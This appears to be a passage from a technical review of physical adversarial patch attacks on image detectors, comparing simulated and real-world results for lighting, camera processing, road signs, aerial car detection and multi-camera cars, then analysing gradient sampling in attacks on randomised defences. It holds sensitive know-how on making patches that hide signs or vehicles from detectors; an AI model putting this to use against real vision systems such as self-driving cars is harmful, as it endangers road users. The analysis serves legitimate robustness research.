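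Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared physical and digital changes in a controlled indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed two kinds of patch from earlier work on ordinary paper. One was meant to suppress YOLOv3's detections wherever it was placed in the scene, and the other had to overlap the object it was meant to hide from YOLOv5. They controlled the light with a colour-changing lamp. They ran most of the tests with one webcam and repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second.

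Physical and digital results agreed fairly well on the effects of geometry. The YOLOv3 patch kept working when turned away from the camera by up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working beyond about 20 degrees of in-plane rotation. Lennon and colleagues likewise found that patches tolerate yaw better than roll. Larger patches worked better in both settings, and the digital patch was generally stronger. Schack and colleagues say the YOLOv5 patch also worked relatively well up to 30 degrees, but this depended on the object. When they turned the patch on the tennis racket 30 degrees about one out-of-plane axis, the detector's confidence rose from 0.13 to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other.

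Brightness produced a clearer difference. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure so that more light made the picture brighter. The printed YOLOv3 patch worked in dim light, but once the image started to clip, meaning that bright areas reached the highest value a pixel can hold, YOLOv3 did as well as it did without any patch. The digital patch was about equally effective at every brightness.

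Clipping destroys information. If two neighbouring areas should have values of 1.3 and 1.6 but the scale ends at 1, both come out as 1 and the edge between them disappears. A linear brightness change can't do this, however strong, but an attacker can easily add a clipping step to the simulation and then choose the right range to model overexposure. This step also gives the optimiser useful information, because a clipped pixel has zero gradient and can't contribute to the attack in that view.

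The YOLOv5 patch mostly worked better in bright light. The table shows the detector's confidence in each object. Lower confidence means a stronger attack. The values without a patch were measured in normal lighting.

| Object | No patch | Patch at 6 lux | Patch at 15 lux | Patch at 61 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Plant | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
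| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Schack and colleagues suggest that this patch may have had fewer bright spots and therefore clipped less. That wouldn't explain why the tennis racket attack worked in dim light and largely failed in bright light. These results come from one scene and one patch of each kind, so they don't show whether bright light generally helps or harms an attack.

The tests with coloured light showed the largest gap between simulated and real results. The printed YOLOv3 patch failed when the lamp's hue was set between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly blue to violet. Simulated hue shifts disturbed the patch only slightly, and did so between 150 and 200 degrees. The YOLOv5 patch also had trouble above a threshold of about 200 to 250 degrees, depending on the object, and in reddish light below about 40 degrees.

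Schack and colleagues trained a small network to choose the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would best match the simulation to a photograph taken under the coloured lamp. YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 0.40 in the physical scene and 0.14 in the matched digital one, so the simulation made the patch look much more effective than it was.

These two numbers appear to come from a single pair of images, and the matching network was trained on only 23 photographs. A better-trained network might have found a closer match, but some of the gap would probably remain because all four changes act on colours the camera has already recorded. Schack and colleagues also used ready-made patches, so they tested how well digital changes predict physical ones, but not whether optimising with a better model of light would have produced a more robust patch.

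Roughly simulating a missing effect may not be enough. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, for example, simulated weather did not reliably improve the patches.

### Sensor noise and image processing

Sensor noise is easier to cover than coloured light. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds with three cameras, and the largest change in any colour value between consecutive photographs averaged 75 out of 255. The strongest noise setting that Athalye and colleagues used would change about 4% of colour values by more than that, so their range is wide enough. Real noise can still differ in structure, because a camera's noise reduction and compression leave errors that spread over neighbouring pixels, whereas simulated noise is usually independent for each pixel.

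A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue, so the processor first fills in the missing colours (demosaicing). It may then reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust colour and contrast. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested whether an attack made for one processor works on another. They used two hardware processors and two simple software ones, each followed by a ResNet-101 classifier. They photographed 1,000 images on a monitor and added a small perturbation to the raw sensor data for each.

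When an attack is tested on the processor it was made for, the table shows the percentage of images classified as the attacker's target. In all other cases, it shows the percentage misclassified in any way, which is easier for an attack to achieve.

| Made for | Myriad 2 (hardware) | Mali C71 (hardware) | Demosaicing and smoothing | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 28.4 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
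| Mali C71 | 34.3 | 94.4 | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 29.8 | 18.9 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 98.2 |

Even by the easier test, most attacks lost more than half of their success on a different processor. The exception was attacks made for the pipeline with smoothing, which nearly always worked without it. Attacks made without smoothing usually failed when Phan and colleagues added it. This is probably because smoothing forces the attack to use coarser patterns, while attacks made without it can depend on detail that it would remove. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the camera should err towards simulating more smoothing.

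Phan and colleagues also made attacks that work with one processor but not the others, by adding a penalty for changing the predictions made with the other processors. The attacks still succeeded on more than 92% of images with the intended processor, but on fewer than 5% with any other. A similar attack on lenses, displayed on a monitor so that the light passed through real glass, succeeded 90% of the time with the intended lens and under 10% with the other.

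Hardware processors don't provide gradients, so the attacker has to train a network to approximate them. Phan and colleagues found that such a network could produce realistic pictures but gradients too inaccurate for a successful attack. Training it further on perturbed images solved the problem.

These attacks used faint perturbations, each made for a single image, without averaging over transformations. Printed patches have larger and bolder shapes, so they should be less sensitive to the processor.

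### Patches across six cameras

*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested printed patches with two conventional cameras and four phones. With each device, the researchers took 20 photographs of a participant carrying each patch, and they counted an attack as successful if YOLOv5 missed the person.

Their method simulates the camera with a network that has six adjustable settings, covering steps such as noise reduction, contrast and colour correction. The optimiser alternates between improving the patch for 20 steps and searching for 20 steps for the camera settings that make it least effective. The patch therefore has to work under the worst settings found so far. Wei and colleagues compared this with a version that draws the settings at random, as EOT normally would, and one with no camera model.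 The table shows success rates in percent and includes two older attacks, AdvPatch and T-SEA.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New method, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| New method, random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
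| New method, worst settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 96 |

Drawing the camera settings at random helped in digital tests but not in the photographs. Searching for the worst settings raised the mean from 70% to 96%. One possible explanation is that most random settings are harmless to the patch, so they hardly affect the average that the optimiser improves. The result suggests that adding a transformation to the family and sampling it uniformly may not always be enough. However, Wei and colleagues appear to have printed only one patch for each version, so some of the difference could come from chance in the optimisation.

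They argue that earlier attacks were unreliable because they overlooked the camera. Their results only partly support this. The new method beat AdvPatch by more than 50 percentage points even without a camera model, so most of the improvement came from something other than the camera model. The differences between devices are also hard to interpret with so few photographs. If a patch had a 70% chance of success on every device, 20 photographs from each would typically produce a gap of about 25 points between the best and worst devices by chance. The patch made without a camera model had a gap of 30 points.

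Wei and colleagues also describe camera processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks. In their digital tests, however, all four simulated camera settings raised the success rates of both AdvPatch and the new method. AdvPatch's rate rose from 20% to between 23% and 38%.

The camera model doesn't include exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. Their success across six devices therefore doesn't show that the attack would work in overexposed images, where the YOLOv3 patch failed in tests by Schack and colleagues.

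Later work also simulates camera processing in other attacks. *ISPCloak* (2026) mentions ProjAttacker, which does this when optimising projected patterns. *ISPCloak* itself uses real sensor noise and a camera's processing steps to disguise AI-generated images from detectors, without optimising a pattern.

### Compression and controlled capture

Many systems compress a picture before a model receives it. Kurakin and colleagues found that JPEG compression could undo many faint adversarial perturbations, but it did not have this effect on the printed patches tested by Wei and colleagues. When they compressed their photographs as a possible defence, the attack's success rate rose from 70% to 91% for the patch without a camera model and from 68% to 89% for the patch with random settings. It fell slightly, from 96% to 93%, for the patch with the worst settings. They give no reason for the increase.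 The three versions performed almost equally well after compression, so the benefit of the more elaborate camera model may depend on how the picture is processed after it is taken.

Mismatch matters less when the attacker can predict the capture conditions. *CAAP* (2026) simulates the capture process while optimising an attack on palmprint recognition, and reports that printed patches remained highly effective in untargeted attacks. The researchers matched the lighting and camera set-up to the original palmprint data as closely as they could. They also printed each pattern in black and white and in random colours with the same greyscale appearance, which makes errors in hue matter less.

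*CAAP* counts a targeted attack as successful if at least one of a person's 20 photographs matches the chosen identity. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of matching, the success rate under this rule would be 88%. The rule may suit a scanner that allows repeated attempts, but it would greatly overstate how often the same patch works when the camera takes only one picture.

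## What do tests in real scenes show that the simulated transformations missed?

The two sides in the 2017 dispute over adversarial signs and moving vehicles were partly arguing from different experiments. Lu and colleagues, who argued that changing distance and angle make the signs harmless, perturbed photographs of real stop signs and printed them on A4 paper. They reasoned that a sheet that small, seen from 1.5 metres or less, looks like a full-size sign a few metres away. None of their three attack methods simulated a change of view. Athalye's reply did simulate changes of scale and angle, but it used a picture of a cat and attacked a classifier, which labels a whole image without having to locate objects in it. Neither side had tried EOT on a road sign and a detector.

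Ivan Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs with posters and stickers, and the signs fooled a classifier from a range of distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

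They think cropping explains the difference. Evtimov's team cropped each picture to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector draws its own box around the sign, and the box is often off-centre. A common standard accepts a box if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of their combined area. A box of the right size can therefore be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass, because the shared area is then 2/3 of a box and the combined area is 4/3. The software introduces this shift after the camera has taken the picture, so an attacker who considers only roads and weather would leave it out of the transformation distribution.

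The October results are weak evidence about detectors in general, because Evtimov's team had never optimised the signs against one. Lu and colleagues accept that detectors may not be immune, and claim only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object. The attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) soon did so, hiding stop signs from YOLOv3 at up to 25 metres. Later researchers have mostly studied how far simulated success rates can be trusted.

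### Patches on 14,651 photographed signs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) digitally pasted patches onto 14,651 real traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. They fitted a perspective transformation to each sign, usually from four points on its outline, so that the patch matches the sign's slant and size. They also fitted a lighting transformation, which changes each patch value $P$ to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. Both come from the range of pixel values on the photographed sign. If a shaded sign has $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the patch's black becomes 0.1 and its white 0.4, so the patch keeps 30% of its contrast.

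The rendering was checked against photographs of 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch. A perspective transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and scaling alone. The simple lighting formula matched the photographed colours at least as well as the alternatives tested.

They compared these signs with a more common test, which places a drawing of a sign at random on a background photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives success rates in percent for three detectors. An attack succeeds if the detector recognises the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch.

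| Patch size | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | drawn | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| 10 × 10 inches | photographed | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | drawn | 88.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| 10 × 20 inches | photographed | 56.1 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| two of 10 × 20 inches | drawn | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| two of 10 × 20 inches | photographed | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

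Tests on the drawn signs overestimated attack success by 29 to 50 percentage points for the smallest patch and by 13 to 18 for the largest. They also poorly predicted which kinds of sign are easiest to attack.

The table compares patches that Hingun and colleagues optimised and tested on drawn signs with patches they optimised and tested on photographed ones, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. They separated the two changes in a further test, using a version of Faster R-CNN that they had trained to resist patches. Small patches optimised on drawn signs succeeded 43.9% of the time on drawn signs but only 2.7% of the time on photographed ones. Patches optimised on photographed signs succeeded 5.1% of the time on photographed signs. The more realistic distribution nearly doubled the success rate on photographed signs but recovered very little of the drop from 43.9%.

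Hingun and colleagues found that lighting mattered more than geometry. Leaving out the lighting transformation raised measured attack success by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, while simplifying the geometry had a much smaller effect. They say this explains why synthetic tests overestimate attacks, but it probably explains only part of the overestimate. For the smallest patch, synthetic tests overestimated success on these two detectors by 34 and 50 points, so lighting would explain a little under half if the comparison used that patch size. Small, distant or partly hidden signs may explain some of the rest.

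Adding random colour changes while optimising the patches did not help either. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs without this step and 15.5 to 16.1% with it. This may be because the patches had already gone through lighting fitted to real photographs. Another possible reason is that shade reduces contrast, and an attacker who has already used black and white ink can't print anything with more contrast to compensate.

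### One patch from many positions

REAP covers thousands of scenes but shows each sign from only one position. *AdvScene*, by Yuan and Zhang, keeps a single patch in place and moves the camera around it. The method reconstructs a real scene from photographs by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs that a computer can render from new positions. It then adds blobs to the object's surface to reproduce a patch that an existing attack has optimised from one view. Further constraints keep the patch attached to the surface and out of the background.

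For a physical check, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 images per scene and rendered the reconstruction from matching camera positions. They also tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded against a vision transformer, a type of image classifier.

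| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 63 | 50 | 59 |
| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30 | 58 | 32 |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 61 | 44 | 64 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49 | 47 | 53 |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 67 | 56 | 62 |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 25 | 14 | 42 |
| over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20 | 8 | 35 |
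| all | all | 45 | 52 | 46 |

The flat overlay overestimates the overall success rate by only about 6 points because its errors partly cancel. It greatly overestimates success in close, slanted views and underestimates it in most others. An attacker who compared only the simulated and real averages would think the simulation was nearly right.

Angle alone doesn't explain the losses, because real patches almost never worked beyond 45 degrees from less than a metre away but worked 67% of the time at such angles from 1 to 3 metres. I would not read much into the 67% figure. The tests used only seven objects, so results at different distances may come mostly from different objects or angles, and the views may not have extended past the 60-degree limit found in earlier tests. The effect of distance is clearer, with success in frontal views falling from 61% to 25% beyond 3 metres. *AdvScene* underestimated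 that loss. Yuan and Zhang attribute the underestimate to reconstruction and camera-position errors, which matter more when the object fills few pixels, and therefore base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

They also tested attacks that hide traffic signs in 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Success depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way makes the sign more slanted and moving it the other way makes it less so. A symmetrical range of angles, such as −35 to 35 degrees, would draw half its samples from a side where no car in that lane sees the sign. The range over which the attacks worked also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in the same scenes. These tests changed one setting at a time, so they can't show what happens when a sign is both farther away and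 more slanted.

### Cars seen from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from an overhead YOLOv3 detector. They filmed a side street from a height of 40 metres on a building, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a printed 1.2 by 0.8 metre sheet on the car's roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. The simulation resized the patches, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, and varied brightness, contrast and noise.

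The tests measured the fall in the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a region contains an object) rather than a success rate. The printed results below are for stationary cars in sunlight.

| Place and design | Random pattern, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 75% (grey car), 72% (white car) |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
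| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 49% (grey car), 25% (white car) |

On the side street, the roof patch was no less effective printed than in simulation, whereas the strips were the better design in simulation and the worse one when printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* suggests that the strips depend on their exact position around the car, so small placement errors, partial obstruction and changes of viewpoint weaken them. This seems plausible, and the simulation may have contributed because its listed transformations don't include a sideways shift between the strips and the car. Parking slightly off-centre would cause such a shift, but a roof patch moves with the car. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the strips.

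The car park results are harder to explain because the roof patch lost most of its effect on one car and much of it on the other. Both printed patches did no better than a random pattern did digitally. A third car, a blue one in the shade, had a 79% reduction, but it differed from the others in colour as well as light, and the detector was already less confident about it without a patch. Du and colleagues printed no random patterns, so the tests can't separate the effect of the optimised design from the effect of covering part of the roof. The digital and printed percentages are also calculated from scores averaged in slightly different ways.

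The 2026 study adds new digital tests but credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, so the two papers report only one field test between them. The study concludes that adding simulated weather to the optimisation is unhelpful, because the objectness score then fell less (by 54% instead of 73% for the roof patch). But average precision, where a lower value also means a stronger attack, was lower when weather was included (4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof patch). It was lower for all three designs, including a new one with strips on only two sides, whether or not the test images contained weather. Which transformation distribution looks better therefore depends on the measure. The physical results can't settle the question because Du and colleagues printed only patches optimised without weather.

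### Three cameras at once

A self-driving car may capture the same patch with several cameras at once. In the three-camera tests by Răduţoiu and colleagues, the cameras were 70 centimetres apart, so from a metre away the outer two filmed the screen at about 35 degrees, the edge of the simulated range.

Fooling all of them together is a stricter demand than a high average over single views. Suppose an attack succeeds on each camera in 80% of scenes. The average is 80% however the failures fall. If the attack always fails on all three cameras together, it fools all three in 80% of scenes. If the failures are independent, the figure is $0.8^3$, or 51%, and if no two failures ever coincide it is only 40%. In general, with success rates $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$,

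$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 2 \;\le\; P(\text{all three}) \;\le\; \min(s_1, s_2, s_3)$$

(or zero on the left, if the sum is below 2). EOT optimises an average, which contains no information about whether the failures coincide.

The study's new method, Transcender-MC, combines the 3D rendering described earlier with three simultaneous views of each scene during optimisation. Its patches fooled all three cameras in 33% of cases, compared with 22% for patches made with ShapeShifter's flat distortions. The "11%" in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. 3D rendering contributed at most 4 of those points, because the rate with rendering but without the three simultaneous views was 26% according to one passage and 22% according to another.

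It is less clear why the three views helped. If the optimiser simply averages their losses, the expected result is the same as for three separate draws from the same camera positions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac13(L_1+L_2+L_3)\right] = \tfrac13\left(\mathbb{E}[L_1]+\mathbb{E}[L_2]+\mathbb{E}[L_3]\right)$$

To optimise for fooling all three cameras at once, the attacker would minimise something like $\mathbb{E}[\max(L_1,L_2,L_3)]$, which depends on the camera where the attack does worst in each scene. Răduţoiu and colleagues don't describe such a loss. Their gain may instead come from the extra views in each step, or from camera positions farther to the side.

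A harder test showed the weakness of flat distortions more clearly. The researchers rendered the patches on a virtual billboard, turned it by random angles and displayed the result on the same screen. Only 3% of ShapeShifter's "person" patches fooled all three cameras, down from 48%, compared with 22% for Transcender-MC on the billboard. Răduţoiu and colleagues blame the rotation. Bending can't be the cause because a billboard is flat, but the patch may also have filled less of the screen.

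How much the stricter demand matters depends on how the car combines its cameras. These patches make the detector report something that isn't there, so if the car reacts to a detection from any one camera, the attacker needs to fool only one. Transcender-MC did this in 71% of cases and ShapeShifter in 51%. Under the same rule, an attacker using a patch to hide a real object would have to fool every camera that can see the object.

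### A sign reader in a production car

Morgulis and colleagues tested printed speed-limit signs on a commercial car whose software they could not inspect. They first made about 1,500 candidate signs to fool their own classifiers and showed them on a television to a camera 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. A different classifier classified the camera's images. Only about 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it read the unaltered sign correctly, and the researchers chose the signs to print from these.

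The track tests involved driving past the signs at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, in different parts of the lane and at different times of day. The success rate of about 40% mentioned earlier includes signs that made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, but not signs it ignored.

The signs that worked did so on almost every lap. If speed, light or lane position had decided the outcome, the same sign would probably have worked on some laps and failed on others. The failures more likely came from differences between the car's software and the classifiers used to make and screen the signs, which better simulation of the road would not fix. The 40% figure is also a poor guide to how often an unscreened sign would work, since the researchers first guessed that fewer than 5% would transfer to an unknown system.

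### How much can a small field test prove?

Hingun and colleagues object that most field tests use too few images for statistical conclusions, and that differences in printers, angles, distances and lighting make papers hard to compare. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still give no success rates for their physical tests in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They describe consistently high success in the physical world but support this only with example pictures.

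A large number of video frames doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. If a test has $k$ videos of $m$ frames each, and the outcomes of any two frames in the same video have correlation $\rho$, the frames carry about as much information as

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight videos of 500 frames with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 16 independent frames. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames of cars with patches on the side street, but used only three cars and two sites in the whole study, so the frame count makes their evidence look stronger than it is.

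Favourable positions are also a concern, although an awkward position can mislead in the other direction. In the first tests by Lu and colleagues, YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at the longer distance. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only views in which the model is right without the patch, as Hingun and colleagues and Morgulis and colleagues do, or by subtracting the model's error rate without the patch, as Yuan and Zhang do for hiding attacks.

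High success in small tests may come from large patches as well as good positions. Hingun and colleagues point out that two earlier field studies of stop signs used patches about as large as the biggest in their own tests, two sheets of 10 by 20 inches. In their tests, patches of that size succeeded on 82 to 86% of the signs in street photographs, across all distances and lighting. Those rates may be too high for printed patches, since the attack tests pasted every patch digitally and the lighting formula can't reproduce glare or a printer's colour errors.

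## How many transformations must be sampled, and why does gradient variance matter?

Even if the simulated conditions matched the real ones exactly, the attacker could only estimate the average gradient from a limited number of random draws. Increasing the sample count, the number of transformations averaged at each step, makes this estimate less noisy but increases computation proportionally, because each draw needs its own pass through the model. Published attacks use anywhere from one draw per step to a thousand.

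### How averaging reduces the noise

Hold the image fixed, and let $g$ be the gradient for one randomly drawn transformation. Its mean over the transformation distribution, $\mu$, is the gradient the attacker wants. The gradient variance is $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mu\rVert^2$, the average squared distance between a single draw and that mean. For $m$ independent draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i-\mu\Big\rVert^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{V}{m}$$

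The cross terms disappear because the product of the errors from two independent draws averages zero. Averaging ten samples therefore divides the variance by ten. The typical length of the error falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) use this result to analyse a defence that adds random noise to every image before classifying it. They point out that the attacker needs $V/m$ to be small relative to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. They also compared the gradients for 32 draws of noise on each of 100 images. When they only added noise to an existing network, two gradients for the same image had a mean cosine of 0.43. After they trained small extra components to cope with the noise, the mean was 0.001, so the gradients were almost perpendicular.

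These cosines give a rough idea of how many samples an attack needs. If all the gradients have the same length and the average cosine between two of them is $r$, then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is a share $r$ of the squared length of one gradient, and $V$ is the remaining $1-r$. The relative squared error is then

$$\frac{V}{m\lVert\mu\rVert^2}=\frac{1-r}{m\,r}$$

At a cosine of 0.43, averaging ten samples reduces the squared error of the gradient estimate to about $0.13\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. At a cosine of 0.001, the squared error after ten samples is about $100\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and the attacker needs roughly a thousand samples to reduce it to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

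The same cosine determined the perturbation's size in the earlier linear example. Views with poorly aligned gradients therefore make an attack both more visible and slower to compute, and drawing more samples reduces only the noise in the gradient estimate.

### The chance of moving a pixel the right way

Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget usually use only the sign of the averaged gradient, moving each colour value up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean 0.2 standard deviations above zero. The average of $m$ draws has a standard deviation $\sqrt m$ times smaller, so its sign is correct with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt m)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

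| Samples per step | Chance of the correct sign | Average movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.16α |
| 10 | 74% | 0.47α |
| 40 | 90% | 0.79α |

A mean this weak is realistic. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) measured a gradient-sign variance of 0.97 for a standard EOT attack on a heavily randomised classifier. A sign is either +1 or −1, so its variance is one minus the square of its mean. A variance of 0.97 therefore means that a single draw has the more common sign about 59% of the time.

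Averaging ten draws makes each step more reliable, but the attacker could use the same computation for ten separate steps. Ten single-sample steps of 0.3α move the value by 0.47α on average, the same as one averaged step. The result varies by about 0.93α between attempts, compared with 0.88α for the averaged step. In this example, averaging within a step has almost the same effect as taking more, smaller steps.

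### What convergence theory predicts

A standard result about stochastic gradient descent leads to the same conclusion. As Sitawarin and colleagues explain, if the problem is smooth and convex (with no separate local optima to get stuck in) and the gradient variance is at most $\sigma^2$, the error after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}$$

with a suitable step size. The first term would remain even with exact gradients, because the optimiser needs time to travel from its starting point. The second comes from noise.

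Averaging $m$ samples replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Now fix the total number of gradient computations at $N=mT$, so that more samples mean fewer steps:

$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{mT}}=\frac mN+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The noise term no longer depends on the number of samples per step, and the other term grows with it. The theory therefore predicts no gain from averaging when the total number of gradient samples is fixed. With $N=1{,}000$, $\sigma=1$ and all constants set to 1, the error is 0.033 for one sample per step, 0.042 for ten and 0.132 for a hundred.

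If the number of steps is instead fixed at 100, raising the sample count from one to ten reduces the error from 0.11 to 0.042 but takes ten times as much computation. Averaging can also save time on hardware that processes ten draws in parallel about as fast as one.

When an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, taking more or smaller steps may not make up for sampling too few transformations. Suppose the gradient for a colour value is −1 in nine out of ten views and +20 in the remaining one. The mean is +1.1, so the value should rise. A single draw has the correct sign only 10% of the time, so an attack that samples one view per step tends to lower the value, regardless of the number or size of its steps. Averaging ten samples per step gives the correct sign 65% of the time, and averaging forty gives it 92% of the time.

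Such lopsided gradients are plausible in targeted attacks, because the logarithm in the EOT objective gives failing views much larger gradients than successful ones. Taking the sign of each draw's gradient separately turns the average into a majority vote among the views, so a rare failing view no longer gets extra weight.

A neural network's loss is also non-convex. It has many local optima, and noisy steps may lead the optimiser towards a worse one or out of a bad one. The convergence result doesn't cover either possibility, so experiments are needed to measure the effect of the noise.

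### Experiments at equal cost

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, compared attacks on randomised defences by their total number of gradient computations. These defences transform each image at random before classifying it, so the attacker faces the same kind of problem as in EOT, except that the transformations come from the defender instead of the camera.

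One defence rotated each image by a random angle within 90 degrees of upright. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 8/255, attacks using 50 steps with one sample each and attacks using 10 steps with five samples each both succeeded 100% of the time when untargeted and 99.0% when targeted. This agrees with the theory, but the success rates were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a difference.

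Gao and colleagues also repeated five published attacks without averaging:

| Defence | Original steps × samples | Original success | Steps with one sample | Success with one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
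| Statistical test for adversarial images | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Against random resizing and padding, the one-sample attack needed 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that an ordinary iterative attack already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new random draw. They think most of the defences were not random enough to make EOT necessary. The original attackers were trying to break the defences and had little reason to minimise the number of samples, so the large counts in their papers are not evidence that so many were needed.

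Averaging did help against strong noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to colour values between 0 and 1, targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps of ten samples, compared with 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one sample. With about a thousand images, the 5.5-percentage-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At half that noise level, the one-sample attack performed well if it ran for enough steps.

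A badly chosen step size is also an unlikely explanation, because these figures come from the best of several sizes. In an appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, one-sample attacks worked better with small steps and averaged attacks with larger ones. Against the discontinuous activation function, a one-sample attack with small steps and an averaged attack with larger steps reduced accuracy at almost the same rate per gradient computation. Comparing sample counts at a single step size could therefore favour either method.

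Attackers may also need fewer samples for transformations that the model met in training than for unfamiliar ones. In a further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Gao and colleagues used noise of standard deviation 0.25 and attacks with 20 samples per step. Targeted attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on a network that had never seen noisy images and 29.5% of the time on one trained with them. Training with noise made the predictions less sensitive to it and probably also made the gradients more consistent.

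### Reducing the noise without drawing more samples

Sitawarin and colleagues studied a much more random defence. It draws from 33 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, colour changes, compression and cropping, and applies several in random order. It then averages the classifier's predictions over 20 transformed copies of the image. The researchers tuned the settings to make the defence as strong as possible, and attacked it with a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

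| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Standard EOT, with the same order of transformations for all samples in a step | 51.4% |
| New loss and modified gradients, without momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum, without the new loss | 23% |
| New loss, modified gradients and aggregated momentum | 6.3% |

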